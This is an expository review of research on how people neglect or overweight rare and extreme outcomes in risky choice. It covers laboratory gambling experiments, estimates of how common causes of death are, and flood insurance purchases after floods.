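In the small-samples algorithm, every past outcome is equally likely to be recalled. People, however, recall their best and worst results more readily than the rest, so one large loss or windfall could outweigh many ordinary results. In this research, an extreme outcome is the best or worst outcome a person experiences in a given setting, whether or not it is rare. A loss of 40 points is extreme in a game where it is the worst outcome, but not in a game where people also lose 400.

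### Best and worst outcomes at even odds

Gambles with two equally likely outcomes let researchers study the effect of extreme outcomes separately from that of rare ones. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, Ludvig and Spetch (2011) had students choose between coloured doors on a screen. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave either 40 points or nothing, with equal chances. Two more doors took away the same amounts. In rounds when the students read the odds, they gambled more on losses than on gains, as prospect theory predicts. In rounds when they learned what the doors did by clicking on them, they gambled more on gains than on losses. No outcome was rare, so neglect of rare outcomes cannot explain the reversal.

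The researchers attribute this to people giving extra weight to the best and worst outcomes in the game, which were +40 and −40, and not to the 0 in the middle. A gamble that might win 40 would then look better than it is, and one that might lose 40 would look worse. In *Comparative inspiration*, Madan, Ludvig and Spetch review 15 of their group's experiments, with more than 1,300 people. In some of these, people could only gain. They chose between a sure 60 and a gamble on 40 or 80, and between a sure 20 and a gamble on 0 or 40. They gambled more in the first choice, which included the best outcome, than in the second, which included the worst. Because there were no losses, a different attitude to gains and losses can't explain this result.

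Across the experiments, people clearly avoided the gamble with the worst outcome but were close to indifferent about the gamble with the best one. Bad extremes therefore seem to affect choices more than good ones.

After people had made their choices, Madan and his colleagues showed them each door and asked which outcome came to mind first and how often each had occurred. People tended to name the extreme outcome first and to judge it more frequent than the other, although the two had been equally common. Those who first thought of the large gain gambled more on gains, and those who first thought of the large loss gambled less on losses. What people remembered was not reliably related to their choices when they were told the odds.

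*Biased confabulation in risky choice* (Mason, Madan and colleagues, 2022) found that people were very poor at recalling the exact outcomes they had seen. Instead, they made up plausible outcomes that were biased towards the extremes. Models in which people draw real past outcomes from memory are therefore a simplification.

Researchers disagree about what makes an outcome extreme. Holwerda and Newell's *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?* distinguishes theories in which only the best and worst outcomes have special influence from theories in which influence grows with distance from the middle. An experiment described by Madan and colleagues suggests that an outcome doesn't have to be the very worst to be overweighted. When outcomes ranged from 5 to 95, people overweighted both 5 and 6, but not 24.

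The effect appears only when people learn from outcomes and when researchers mix high-value and low-value choices, whereas most other experiments present one problem at a time. Another research group found that the effect shrank when payoffs rose into the thousands of points.

### Outcomes that are both rare and extreme

If people neglect rare outcomes and overweight extreme ones, the two tendencies conflict when an outcome is both rare and extreme, as with disasters and windfalls. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023) tested this conflict with 250 students at the University of Alberta, nine of whom they excluded for failing attention checks. Each student made 288 choices between a gamble and a sure amount equal to its expected value, and saw the outcomes of both options after every choice. Half the choices involved gains and half involved losses.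 For one group of students the rare outcome was the extreme one, and for the other it was an ordinary 0.

| Rare outcome | Gamble | Sure amount | Chose the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme | 10% chance of +40, otherwise 0 | +4 | 24.4% |
| Extreme | 10% chance of −40, otherwise 0 | −4 | 79.1% |
| Not extreme | 10% chance of 0, otherwise +40 | +36 | 91.3% |
| Not extreme | 10% chance of 0, otherwise −40 | −36 | 6.7% |

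The percentages come from the second half of the experiment, after the students had time to learn. In all four problems, most choices were consistent with neglecting the rare outcome. Students usually passed up the rare win of 40 and risked the rare loss of 40.

People neglected rare outcomes less when those outcomes were extreme, but they still neglected them. When the rare outcome was bad, people chose the gamble 79.1% of the time if that outcome was extreme and 91.3% if it was not, a difference of 12.2 percentage points. When the rare outcome was good, they chose the gamble 24.4% of the time if that outcome was extreme and 6.7% if it was not, a difference of 17.7 points.

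Both comparisons were between gains and losses, however. Averaged over the two groups, students gambled on 58% of gain choices and 43% of loss choices. That 15-point gap equals the average of 12.2 and 17.7, so anything that made students gamble more on gains than on losses would have produced the same result. Extremity is the more likely cause, given the earlier experiments with only gains. But the 12 to 18 points probably overstate the effect of extremity on a rare outcome, because in the comparison group the *common* outcome was the extreme one, which would have made students neglect the rare 0 even more.

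Mason and colleagues simulated the choices with the small-samples algorithm and got the best fit when they assumed that people recall three outcomes. Without adjustment, the algorithm predicts the same neglect of rare outcomes in both groups, with people choosing the gamble 27% of the time if the rare outcome is good and 73% if it is bad. The researchers then made extreme outcomes 5% more likely to enter the sample. If that means an extreme rare outcome has a 15% chance of being recalled on each draw instead of 10%, the predictions become 39% and 61% for the group with extreme rare outcomes, and 14% and 86% for the other group. The adjusted model correctly predicts which group neglects rare outcomes more, but the real choices in the group with extreme rare outcomes, 24% and 79%, were closer to the unadjusted model's predictions.

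### Utility-weighted sampling

Remembering extreme outcomes too well may be useful. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, consider someone who has time to think of only a few possible outcomes. Suppose an activity, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet, has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster a billion times worse than anything else at stake. Someone who imagined outcomes as often as they really occur would have to imagine almost 700,000 to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster. With fewer, they would usually take the risk, despite its enormous expected harm.

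Their solution, utility-weighted sampling, makes an outcome come to mind in proportion to

probability × |utility − usual utility|

where the bars mean that only the size of the difference counts. The usual utility is what the person has come to expect from similar choices. In the motorcycle example, the first outcome to come to mind would be the disaster more than 99.8% of the time.

Suppose that for gamble L, utility equals the payoff and the usual utility is zero. The likely gain of 1 scores 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and the rare loss of 150 scores 0.01 × 150 = 1.50. The loss therefore comes to mind 1.50 / (0.99 + 1.50), or 60%, of the time.

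The second step corrects for this over-representation by giving each recalled outcome a weight of 1 divided by its size. A loss of 150 then counts as −1 and a gain of 1 counts as +1, so the person plays L if they recall more gains than losses. Someone who recalls five outcomes this way refuses L 69% of the time, compared with 5% under the plain algorithm. The same percentages apply to accepting the mirror-image gamble W.

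The mathematical argument for the rule concerns two sources of error in a person's estimate of a gamble's value. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and variance is scatter caused by which outcomes the person happens to recall. As people recall more outcomes, the squared bias shrinks faster than the variance, so once they recall enough, the best rule is the one with the least variance. Lieder and colleagues show that sampling in proportion to the formula gives the least variance when the usual utility equals the gamble's true average. People don't know the true average, so they have to use their experience with similar choices instead.

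The bias that remains can be very large. If someone recalls a single outcome of L, their estimate of its value is −150 with probability 0.60 and +1 otherwise, which averages about −90. The true value is −0.51. Sampling at the true rates would give a much smaller error on average, and for L it keeps that advantage until the person recalls about 15 outcomes. Biased recall is supposed to help people who can consider only a few outcomes, but the argument that it improves accuracy is weakest for them. Their yes-or-no decisions still improve because they get the sign of the value right more often, but the prices they set do not. Someone who relied on one recalled outcome would, six times in ten, pay up to 150 to avoid playing L once.

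The rule has had mixed success at predicting choices. Lieder and colleagues tested it on data from the 2010 prediction competitions. For choices from stated odds, its average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.012 for the best version of prospect theory. For repeated choices with feedback, a version that also modelled learning had an error of 0.012, compared with 0.007 for the best model, but this difference was not statistically significant. Few of the competing models apply to both kinds of choice, so the rule's greater scope may justify a slightly worse fit.

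The 2023 experiment is harder to reconcile with the rule. When people compare two options, the rule predicts that each result comes to mind in proportion to its probability times the difference between the payoffs. The gamble on +40 beats the sure 4 by 36 one time in ten and falls short by 4 nine times in ten. Since 0.1 × 36 equals 0.9 × 4, both results should come to mind equally often, and people should choose the gamble about half the time. They chose it 24% of the time. Lieder and colleagues apply this version of the rule to stated odds, and suggest that people who learn from outcomes neglect rare ones because they never met them or gradually forgot them. Mason's students had met the rare outcomes repeatedly, so of these two explanations only forgetting could apply. Spicer and colleagues' findings on typed outcomes also count against the rule.

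### Kisses, electric shocks and probability neglect

An outcome can also stand out because of the feelings it arouses. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that when an outcome is emotional, people overweight small chances more than usual and respond less to changes in the middle of the probability range. In one study, when both prizes were certain, 70% of participants preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star. When the chance of either prize was only 1%, 65% preferred the kiss.

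In another study, people imagined an experiment with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock" (quoted in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*). The median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the median amounts were $1 and $18. The payment to avoid a 1% chance was thus 70% of the payment to avoid a 99% chance for the shock, compared with 6% for the money. Prospect theory's 1992 weights for losses imply about 4%, which is close to the result for money but far below the result for the shock.

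The legal scholar Cass Sunstein generalized from such results in *Probability Neglect* (2002), which argues that when a risk triggers strong emotions, people tend to focus on the bad outcome and neglect how unlikely it is. He and the economist Richard Zeckhauser later asked people how much they would want to be paid to accept either a 1% chance of a shock or a certain shock, and the answers did not differ.

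Sunstein and Zeckhauser also asked students what they would pay to remove a small cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. According to Reason's *Fear Factor*, an emotional account of cancer quadrupled what students would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. Among those who read a vivid description, making the risk ten times larger did not change the amount they would pay.

The answer format may have hidden some of the students' sensitivity to probability. Reason's *Fear Itself* (2011) reports that they ticked amounts on a list that began with $0 and $25. A student willing to pay $2 to avoid one risk and $20 to avoid a risk ten times larger could not choose either amount. But the list can't explain why the emotional account raised the payments. That increase may also be reasonable, if students learned something from the account about how bad cancer is.

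The shock studies have a similar ambiguity. It is obvious roughly how much to pay to avoid a 99% chance of losing $20, but few people know how much they would pay to avoid a shock. Someone who is unsure may give a middling figure at any probability. People can also ignore differences between small probabilities when nothing emotional is at stake, as Perfors and Van Dam's participants largely did.

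The kiss study did not replicate. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), a large project that tested published findings in many places, repeated it and found that people were slightly less inclined to prefer the kiss when it was uncertain, the opposite of the original result. The difference was very small (0.08 standard deviations), but the sample was large enough to rule out an effect close to the original size. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the original studies.

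Other research on emotion and risk has done better, though it tests different claims. Researchers often compare choices between medicines that might have side effects with choices between possible losses of money, and find that people treat the two differently. *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* is one of many studies of this difference, called the affect gap. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022) repeated an experiment on how people judge new technologies. Its two studies confirmed that people who see a technology as risky also tend to see it as less beneficial. However, telling people that the benefits were low did not make them think the risks were higher.

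There is better evidence that vivid descriptions make people willing to pay more to avoid a rare harm than that emotion makes them indifferent to how likely the harm is. Evidence for the second claim still comes mainly from hypothetical questions about what people would pay to avoid shocks and cancer risks.

### Rare rewards early in learning

An outcome can have extra influence for a while just because it is rare, even if it is no larger than usual. Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior parietal cortex mediates rarity-induced decision bias*, had 17 people press a left or right button after hearing one of four animal sounds. For two of the sounds, the left button gave a reward 80% of the time and the right button 20%. For the other two, the odds were reversed. Every reward was the same size.

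While people were still getting fewer than 65% of their choices right, they were more likely to repeat a rewarded choice if it had been the worse button than if it had been the better one. This was measured the next time they heard the same sound. A simulated learner that made the best use of the evidence did the opposite. Mice working for water showed the same bias as people, and it was stronger when the rare reward came 5% of the time than when it came 20%.

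Unrewarded presses had no such effect in people, perhaps because they carried no penalty. Mice, which had to wait three seconds after an unrewarded choice, did react more strongly to punishments that were rare enough.

The finding needs repeating because there were so few human participants. It is still compatible with the neglect of rare outcomes in longer experiments, because it concerns people who don't yet know what usually happens. A surprising win may mislead a beginner but have little effect on someone who has seen many results. Eight of the 17 later chose the better button more than 85% of the time.

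### First experiences

Surveys of gamblers have linked problem gambling to an early big win, but experiments have sometimes failed to find that early wins keep people playing. In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026) tested two ways a first impression might last.

The first method was to vary the odds. In two experiments with 382 students, some people began with gambles that gave the better outcome 80% of the time. This later fell to 50%, then to 20%, and then returned to 50% for the rest of the session. Others had the 80% and 20% periods in the opposite order. People responded to the odds at the start, but by the end their early luck had left no lasting preference for gambling. The only statistically significant difference between groups was in the opposite direction from what a lasting first impression would produce. The sharp change in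 the odds may have prompted people to start learning afresh, so the result doesn't rule out lasting effects where luck changes gradually.

The second approach was to change the range of outcomes. In an online experiment, 372 people chose between doors with sure amounts and doors with gambles whose outcomes ranged from 20 to 80. Early on, one group also saw an extra door that gave either 5 or 95, so 20 and 80 were no longer the worst and best outcomes. A second group saw this door only in the later rounds, and a third never saw it. In a final test without the extra door, the second and third groups both chose the high-value gamble 22 percentage points more often than the low-value one. In the first group, the difference was only 10 percentage points.

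This suggests that people decide early what counts as a bad result and don't fully revise it. Someone who has already seen a 5 finds a 20 less alarming, and the group did take the low-value gamble more often. The evidence is tentative because an overall comparison of the three groups' scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and the planned pairwise comparisons were significant only in one-sided tests. The result for the low-value gamble alone was stronger.

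### When one event outweighs many

A past event can influence a choice from experience only if the person has some memory of it. Remembering extreme outcomes better therefore offers no protection against a first disaster, such as a first house fire. Reading about a risk can influence people who have never experienced it, as it did the students who would pay to avoid cancer from arsenic.

It probably also matters whom the event happened to. The experiments on memory used the participants' own results, or what they would have won or lost by choosing the other door. People mostly hear about others' misfortunes as stories, so the findings on vivid descriptions may be a better guide to the influence of those misfortunes than the findings on remembered outcomes. None of these experiments directly compared events that happened to the participants with events that happened to other people.

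In a preregistered experiment with 277 people, *People Consistently Overweight Extreme Outcomes in Risky Choices, Even after Long Delays* found that people still gave extreme outcomes too much weight when up to seven days passed between learning and choosing. The most recent events do not always have the most influence on choices, as the wavy recency effect shows.

In an experiment that Madan and colleagues describe, each outcome had its own picture, and people were more likely to gamble if they saw the picture for a past win just before choosing, even though it contained no new information about the odds. In another experiment, people who had first practised forming general impressions, instead of recalling specific details, took fewer risks and no longer remembered extreme outcomes better than other outcomes.

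Most everyday risks come without such a reminder, and people then seem more likely to neglect a rare outcome than to overweight it, even if it is extreme. Mason's students had seen the loss of 40 many times but still took the gamble about four times in five.

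## Surveys and judgement tasks on how likely people think rare events are

Someone who keeps taking a gamble after seeing it go wrong may think the loss is rarer than it is, or may know how likely it is and gamble anyway. Researchers can't tell which from choices alone, so they also ask people to judge the probabilities. On average, people overestimate the chance of rare events, sometimes in the same experiments in which they choose as if those events were less likely than they are.

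### The availability heuristic and the causes of death

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone might judge the risk of a heart attack in middle age by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. This shortcut, the availability heuristic, usually works because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall, such as a film about a shark attack.

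*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) examined how common people think 41 causes of death are in the United States. In one experiment, students and members of the League of Women Voters said which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen person, and estimated how many times more likely it was. In another, 74 people estimated the yearly number of deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000.

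| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate, group told about vehicle accidents | Average estimate, group told about electrocution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 64 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Emphysema | 21,730 | 3,009 | 2,696 |
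| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

(The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge answers.)

People overestimated most of the rarest causes of death and underestimated nearly all the common ones. They also gave very different estimates for causes with similar death tolls. They underestimated homicide, which often appears in lists of overestimated risks, but by less than they underestimated emphysema, which killed slightly more people.

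Lichtenstein and her colleagues suspected that people misjudged how often different causes kill partly because some deaths are memorable and widely reported. They found that a local newspaper had reported 278 deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide and none from diabetes, although homicide killed the fewest people of the three. Telling people to avoid such biases did not help.

The estimates are a better guide to how people rank the causes by frequency than to the numbers they have in mind. The group that heard the larger reference figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. One group overestimated deaths from lightning and the other underestimated them. Answers also depended on the form of the question. Motor vehicle accidents killed about 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, but the two groups' separate estimates for each cause implied ratios of 23 and 33. Students who compared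 the two causes directly put the ratio at about 350.

### Random error, acquaintances and the media

People can overestimate rare causes of death without being especially sensitive to vivid ones. *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005) discusses a simpler explanation, regression to the mean. Suppose people's estimates and the true death tolls have the same average and spread on a logarithmic scale, but random errors reduce the correlation between them to 0.8. Causes with true tolls two standard deviations below average then get estimates only 1.6 below, on average, so people seem to overestimate rare causes. But if we instead group causes by people's estimates, those estimated at two standard deviations below average have true tolls only 1.6 below, on average, so people seem to underestimate rare causes.

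Hertwig and his colleagues analysed estimates from students in Berlin in both directions, and the apparent bias reversed. The two curves were not exact mirror images, so random error may not explain everything. Someone who thinks botulism kills hundreds of people a year is still wrong, whether the error comes from news coverage or a vague memory.

To test what people rely on when judging how common something is, the researchers asked 190 students which of two causes of death, two cancers or two infectious diseases was more common. They then compared four explanations by how closely each predicted the share of students who chose each answer.

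| What students might rely on | Typical prediction error, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Cases among family, friends and acquaintances | 19.8 |
| True frequencies, pulled 10% towards the average | 20.5 |
| How often the press mentions the risk | 26.6 |
| The average for the type of risk, such as accidents | 29.2 |

The four explanations are alternative ways to predict the same answers, so these figures are not shares of people's errors. The first two predict the answers almost equally well but fail in different cases. In 199 of the 736 pairs, most students picked the rarer risk. Regression cannot explain this, because moving two numbers towards their average never changes which is larger. Recall of acquaintances predicted 162 of these mistakes, but it also predicted mistakes in 74 pairs that most students got right.

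People also learn little about very rare risks from their acquaintances. In the second experiment, the typical student could recall more cases of one disease than of the other in only about a quarter of the pairs, because many knew nobody who had had either disease. If a disease strikes 1 person in 100,000 each year, someone who keeps up with the health of 200 people for 20 years has only a 4% chance of hearing of a case.

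Press coverage predicted judgements about cancers well but judgements about the other risks poorly. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the 1978 data together with the Berlin data and a later Swiss data set. The media in all three countries gave dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and homicide, too much coverage relative to their death tolls. But people reliably ranked dramatic causes too high only in the 1978 data. Together, the three data sets favoured the conclusion that people do not overestimate dramatic causes relative to other causes.

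Pachur's result undermines the common claim, made by Kahneman in 2011, that "estimates of causes of death are warped by media coverage". However, Pachur compared rankings, and people could exaggerate the number of deaths from dramatic causes and still rank the causes correctly. The result also concerns only the difference between dramatic and undramatic causes, so people may still overestimate rare causes in general.

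### Overestimating a rare outcome and betting against it

In some surveys, people make even larger errors when they state a probability. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, cite one in which teenagers put the chance of dying in the near future at 18.6% on average, when it was really 0.04%. This average may not reflect what most of them believed. It would have been about the same if 37% had answered "50%" to mean they had no idea and everyone else had answered correctly.

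In another survey, Americans thought on average that 38% of smokers would develop lung cancer, while the actual figure was between 6% and 13%. Smokers said the pleasure was worth the risk. People can overestimate a risk and still take it if the benefit is large enough, so a proper test has to fix the benefits as well as the odds.

Barron and Yechiam had students at the Technion choose, in each round, between a sure amount and a gamble with the same average payoff. The students saw the results of both options after each choice, but nobody told them the odds. In the second half of each experiment, they also estimated the chance that the rare outcome would come up in the next round. Its true probability was 15%.

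| Gamble | Sure amount | Average estimate of the 15% chance | Chose the gamble | Students who overestimated the rare outcome but chose as if it were unlikely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lose 20 or nothing | Lose 3 | 27% | 80% | 15 of 24 |
| Lose 3 or lose 1 (for some students, win 1 or win 3) | Lose 1.3 (or win 2.7) | 22% | 81% | 20 of 40 |
| Win 18 or nothing | Win 2.7 | 21% | 23% | 20 of 20 |

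If the chance of losing 20 were really 27%, the first gamble would lose an average of 5.4 points per round, compared with 3 for the sure loss, yet most students gambled. Their choices look even stranger under prospect theory, whose 1992 formula gives a 27% chance of a loss a weight of about 31%. The last column matters most because the group averages could have come from some people who overestimated the loss and others who ignored it.

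Beliefs still had some influence on choices. In the second experiment, students who gave higher estimates gambled less, with a correlation of −0.48. The conflict between estimates and choices also doesn't depend on overestimation. Barron and Yechiam mention sampling experiments in which people's estimates were accurate on average but their choices still suggested that they underweighted rare events.

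Their explanation is that estimates and choices come from different processes. Rare events stand out in memory and random error pushes low estimates upwards, while choices rely on small samples. The latest result also affected estimates and choices differently. After a loss of 20, students in the first experiment put the chance of another at 18%, compared with 28% after a round without a loss. But they gambled slightly less after a loss, 74% of the time instead of 81%, though this difference was not statistically significant in the rounds with estimates. Recency can't be the main cause, because even straight after a loss the students overestimated the chance of another and mostly gambled.

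### Caution after suicide bombings

Barron and Yechiam looked for the same effect of recent events outside the laboratory. Suicide bombers attacked in Israel on 71 of 700 days during the second intifada. In the summer of 2002, the researchers gave questionnaires to 85 Technion students. One group rated how cautious they were the day after a fatal attack and the day after a day without one. Another group rated the chance of an attack on the same two kinds of day. Both used a scale from 1 (much less than usual) to 5 (much more than usual).

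| | After a day without an attack | After a fatal attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caution (43 students) | 2.58 | 3.56 |
| Chance of another attack (42 students) | 3.52 | 2.21 |

Students reported being more cautious when others like them thought another attack was less likely. An attack was actually almost twice as likely on the day after another attack, although the difference was only marginally significant. The students' reported caution therefore matched the record of attacks better than the estimates of likelihood did.

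This is weaker evidence than the laboratory results. Different students answered the two sets of questions, so the study doesn't show that any one student held both views. The students described their caution from memory, whereas insurance sales after a disaster record what people did. The students also didn't give probabilities, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they overestimated the risk. And people can consistently be more careful after an attack while thinking another is less likely. They may stay off buses because they are frightened, or because their families ask them to.

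### Looking for patterns in random results

Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, suggest that the laboratory results don't show a conflict between belief and choice, because people may think the outcomes follow a pattern and try to predict each round.

Suppose someone playing the first gamble thinks the chance of losing 20 is 10% in four rounds out of five, and 95% in the fifth, when a loss seems due. The gamble is better than a sure loss of 3 whenever the chance is below 15%, so this person gambles in four rounds out of five, or 80% of the time. Their average estimate is 27%. Barron and Yechiam found the same two averages. This person is wrong about how the gamble works, but their choice in each round follows from their estimate for that round.

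In three experiments with 412 students in Sydney, Szollosi and colleagues again found that people overestimated the chance of the rare outcome and gambled often. In the last two experiments, about 77% of students gave estimates that rose, or rose and then fell, as rounds passed since the last rare outcome. The other 23% gave estimates that did not depend on how long ago it had occurred. For 83% of students, higher estimates went with less gambling. Estimates and choices both showed the wavy recency effect, as students gave lower estimates and gambled more for about five rounds after a rare loss. Barron and Yechiam, by contrast, had found that people gambled less straight after a loss.

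Looking for patterns could also explain the overestimation, because it makes estimates vary more, and random errors near the bottom of a scale raise the average. Rewarding students for accuracy brought their average estimate closer to 15%, and it was closest among those who only made estimates. Rewarding accuracy also led students who made both estimates and choices to gamble more, though this effect was statistically significant only in the third experiment. Szollosi and colleagues see this as evidence that beliefs influence choices, an influence that models based only on remembered outcomes do not explain.

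After the experiment, students estimated how many rare outcomes they had seen. Their average estimates were between 14.6 and 15.5, slightly below the true number of 18, even though the same students had overestimated the chance of a rare outcome in the next round. Estimating the chance for the next round requires a forecast, while estimating the total relies on memory, so neither answer alone can be treated as a person's one true belief about the risk.

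The explanation accounts for much but not all of the paradox. It requires people to gamble mainly when they think the chance of a loss is below 15%, but the evidence shows only that estimates and choices tend to move together. Szollosi and colleagues also tested only gambles in which the rare outcome was bad. Barron and Yechiam had found the conflict in all 20 students when the rare outcome was a prize. Those students' estimates barely changed after a win, so it is harder to attribute their choices to a belief that a prize was due or had just been used up.

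### The risks people say they face

In these experiments, the researcher decides which risk people think about. To find out which risks people notice for themselves, Frey and Fischer (2025), in *Mapping the Ecology of Risk*, asked people in Switzerland to describe an important decision in which they, or many other people, could take or avoid a risk. They compiled an inventory of 100 choices from 4,380 answers collected in 2019 and 2020.

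The most common choices were whether to accept a new job (229 answers), quit a job without having another (211), invest money (148), drive a car (133), become self-employed (130) and buy a house (96). Work accounted for 32% of the choices, health for 18% and money for 17%. The mix changed little during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the small rise in the share of health risks could have been due to chance.

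In 2023, another 933 people reported how often they had faced each choice. The average was 45 times a year per choice, compared with 26 for a list of 62 choices that researchers often ask about. The 25 most common choices raised the average. People faced them about 168 times a year each, which leaves an average of about four times a year for the other 75.

These frequencies affect how much people can learn from their own results. Suppose a choice that comes up 168 times a year has a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious harm each time. After a year, 99.8% of people will be unharmed, but after 40 years about 6.5% will have been harmed at least once. People have hardly any results of their own to learn from when a choice comes up only a few times in a lifetime.

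Frey and Fischer asked for important decisions and let participants decide what counted as risky, so the inventory is skewed towards choices that people remember and recognise as risks. It may miss habits that people don't think of as choices, which could carry some of the rare dangers they neglect most. The researchers also didn't ask how likely people thought the bad outcomes were. The frequencies are rough because participants reported them from memory, and the researchers excluded 59 people whose figures were implausibly high.

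People who had faced a choice had about 12 times the odds of saying they usually took the risk, compared with people who had to imagine facing it. They may have become bolder because nothing bad happened when they took the risk, but people who like a risk also put themselves in situations where they can take it.

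## Field evidence on rare losses: insurance, disasters and terrorism

Insurance records show when people start and stop paying for protection, so they do not depend on memory as surveys do. Flood insurance in the United States is particularly useful because, for decades, a flood changed what people had experienced without changing the price of insurance or adding much to what they could have known. Ordinary home policies exclude flood damage, and owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy, nearly always from the federal government's National Flood Insurance Program. During those decades the program did not raise the price for homes that had flooded, and most towns have flood records going back decades.

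### Insurance purchases after a flood

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, followed 10,841 American communities from 1990 to 2007. A community counted as flooded if the president had declared a flood disaster in its county and the government had paid for damage to public property in the community itself. Gallagher compared the number of flood insurance policies per person with the level in the year before the flood, adjusting for statewide changes.

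Flood insurance purchases showed no trend before a flood. They were 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher the year after, and then declined steadily. After nine years, the difference from the pre-flood level was no longer statistically significant. After another flood, purchases rose and declined in the same way. Expensive floods had about the same effect as less expensive ones, so people do not seem to have been learning how much damage a flood does.

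These percentages are relative to the number of existing policies. In a town where 10 out of 100 homes have flood insurance, a 9% rise brings the number to about 11, so nearly all the uninsured homes remain uninsured even at the peak.

People also reacted to floods that had not reached them. Gallagher used the boundaries of local television markets, which often extend far beyond a flooded area. In unflooded communities that shared a market with a flooded one, flood insurance purchases rose by about 3%, roughly a third of the rise in flooded communities, and stayed higher for six years. Stations in markets with a declared flood broadcast more than three times as many stories about floods as other stations. Within a market, distance from the flood made no difference. People also did not respond more when the flood hit the county whose flood history most resembled their own, although such a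 flood should be better evidence of their own risk.

### Why a learner with full memory would behave differently

A rise in insurance after a flood does not prove that people are overreacting, since a flood is some evidence that floods are likely. Gallagher therefore worked out how someone who remembered the whole record would respond. After seeing S floods in t years, this person estimates the yearly chance of a flood as

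(S + a) / (t + a + b)

where a and b describe the belief the person started with. The starting estimate is a / (a + b), and larger values of a and b mean that the person holds it more firmly. In a second version, the person gives each past year less weight the longer ago it was.

Suppose two towns have each had five floods in 50 years, one every ten years, the latest six years ago. Residents initially believed that the yearly chance of a flood was 10% (a = 1, b = 9). This year one town floods and the other does not, and then both go ten years without a flood. The forgetful residents in the table give each past year 20% less weight with every year that passes.

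| Residents' estimate of the yearly chance | Flooded town, this year | Other town, this year | Flooded town, ten years later | Other town, ten years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full memory | 11.5% | 9.8% | 9.9% | 8.5% |
| Forgetful | 15.3% | 8.6% | 7.6% | 6.9% |

With full memory, the flooded town's estimate is 17% higher than the other town's, and still is ten years later. With forgetting, the gap starts at 77% and shrinks to 10%.

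Gallagher ran both versions on the record of declared floods from 1958 to 2007. The full-memory version could not match both the size of the jump in purchases and the speed of the decline. According to the American Economic Association's *Will there be a spike in flood insurance take-up in 2016?* (2016), a summary of the study, purchases return to their old level after about 15 years, which is about 15 years sooner than the full-memory version predicts. The versions that fitted best always gave older floods less weight.

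However, insurance purchases could decline after a flood even if no resident forgets it, because people who remember it move away and newcomers may know only about the floods since they arrived. Gallagher simulated a town in which 5.5% of the population was new each year, the national average, and found that this turnover alone could produce the rise and decline in purchases. Purchases also fell faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones. But counties with many newcomers did not respond differently from counties with few. The data count policies per community, so they don't show whether an owner let a policy lapse or sold the house.

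### Later studies and New York after Hurricane Sandy

Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke (2024), in *The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households*, looked only at places where flood insurance is voluntary. They found that insurance adoption rose 7% in the year after a disaster declaration, but the increase disappeared within five years. It faded sooner in inland states than in Gulf and Atlantic coast states, and was substantially larger if there had also been a flood the year before. People responded more when the disaster affected their main home than when it affected another property they owned.

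A study of New York City suggests that people's response to a flood depends on what they expected beforehand. Petkov and Ortega (2024), in *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery*, examined flood insurance before and after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. (The Journal of Risk and Insurance published the work in 2025 as *Learning from experience*.) Sandy flooded 87% of houses in the official flood zone, where the chance of a flood is at least 1% a year, and 32% of those within 250 metres of the zone.

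In 2010, areas mostly inside the zone had about 76 policies per 100 buildings, compared with 26 in areas mostly within 250 metres of it. By 2015, the number had risen by about 18 inside the zone and 15 just outside it. The increase inside the zone then disappeared, but the one just outside lasted until at least 2021, when the data end.

A rule about government aid explains much of the difference. Homeowners who receive federal grants after a flood must keep flood insurance for three years. Many of them receive cheap group policies, which Petkov and Ortega found made up 50% to 70% of the increase inside the zone. When these policies expired, most owners did not replace them with ordinary ones, which cost much more. Kousky (2016), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, had already suggested that aid rules, not psychology, might drive purchases after hurricanes.

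Outside the zone, hardly anyone bought a group policy, and the increase was largest where more houses had flooded. Petkov and Ortega conclude that people there had underestimated their risk and learned from the storm. A lasting response is reasonable, because someone who thought their house was safe learns a great deal from a flood. But some owners may have kept renewing out of habit, and ordinary policies outside the zone were cheap at the time. The evidence also comes from one storm in one city.

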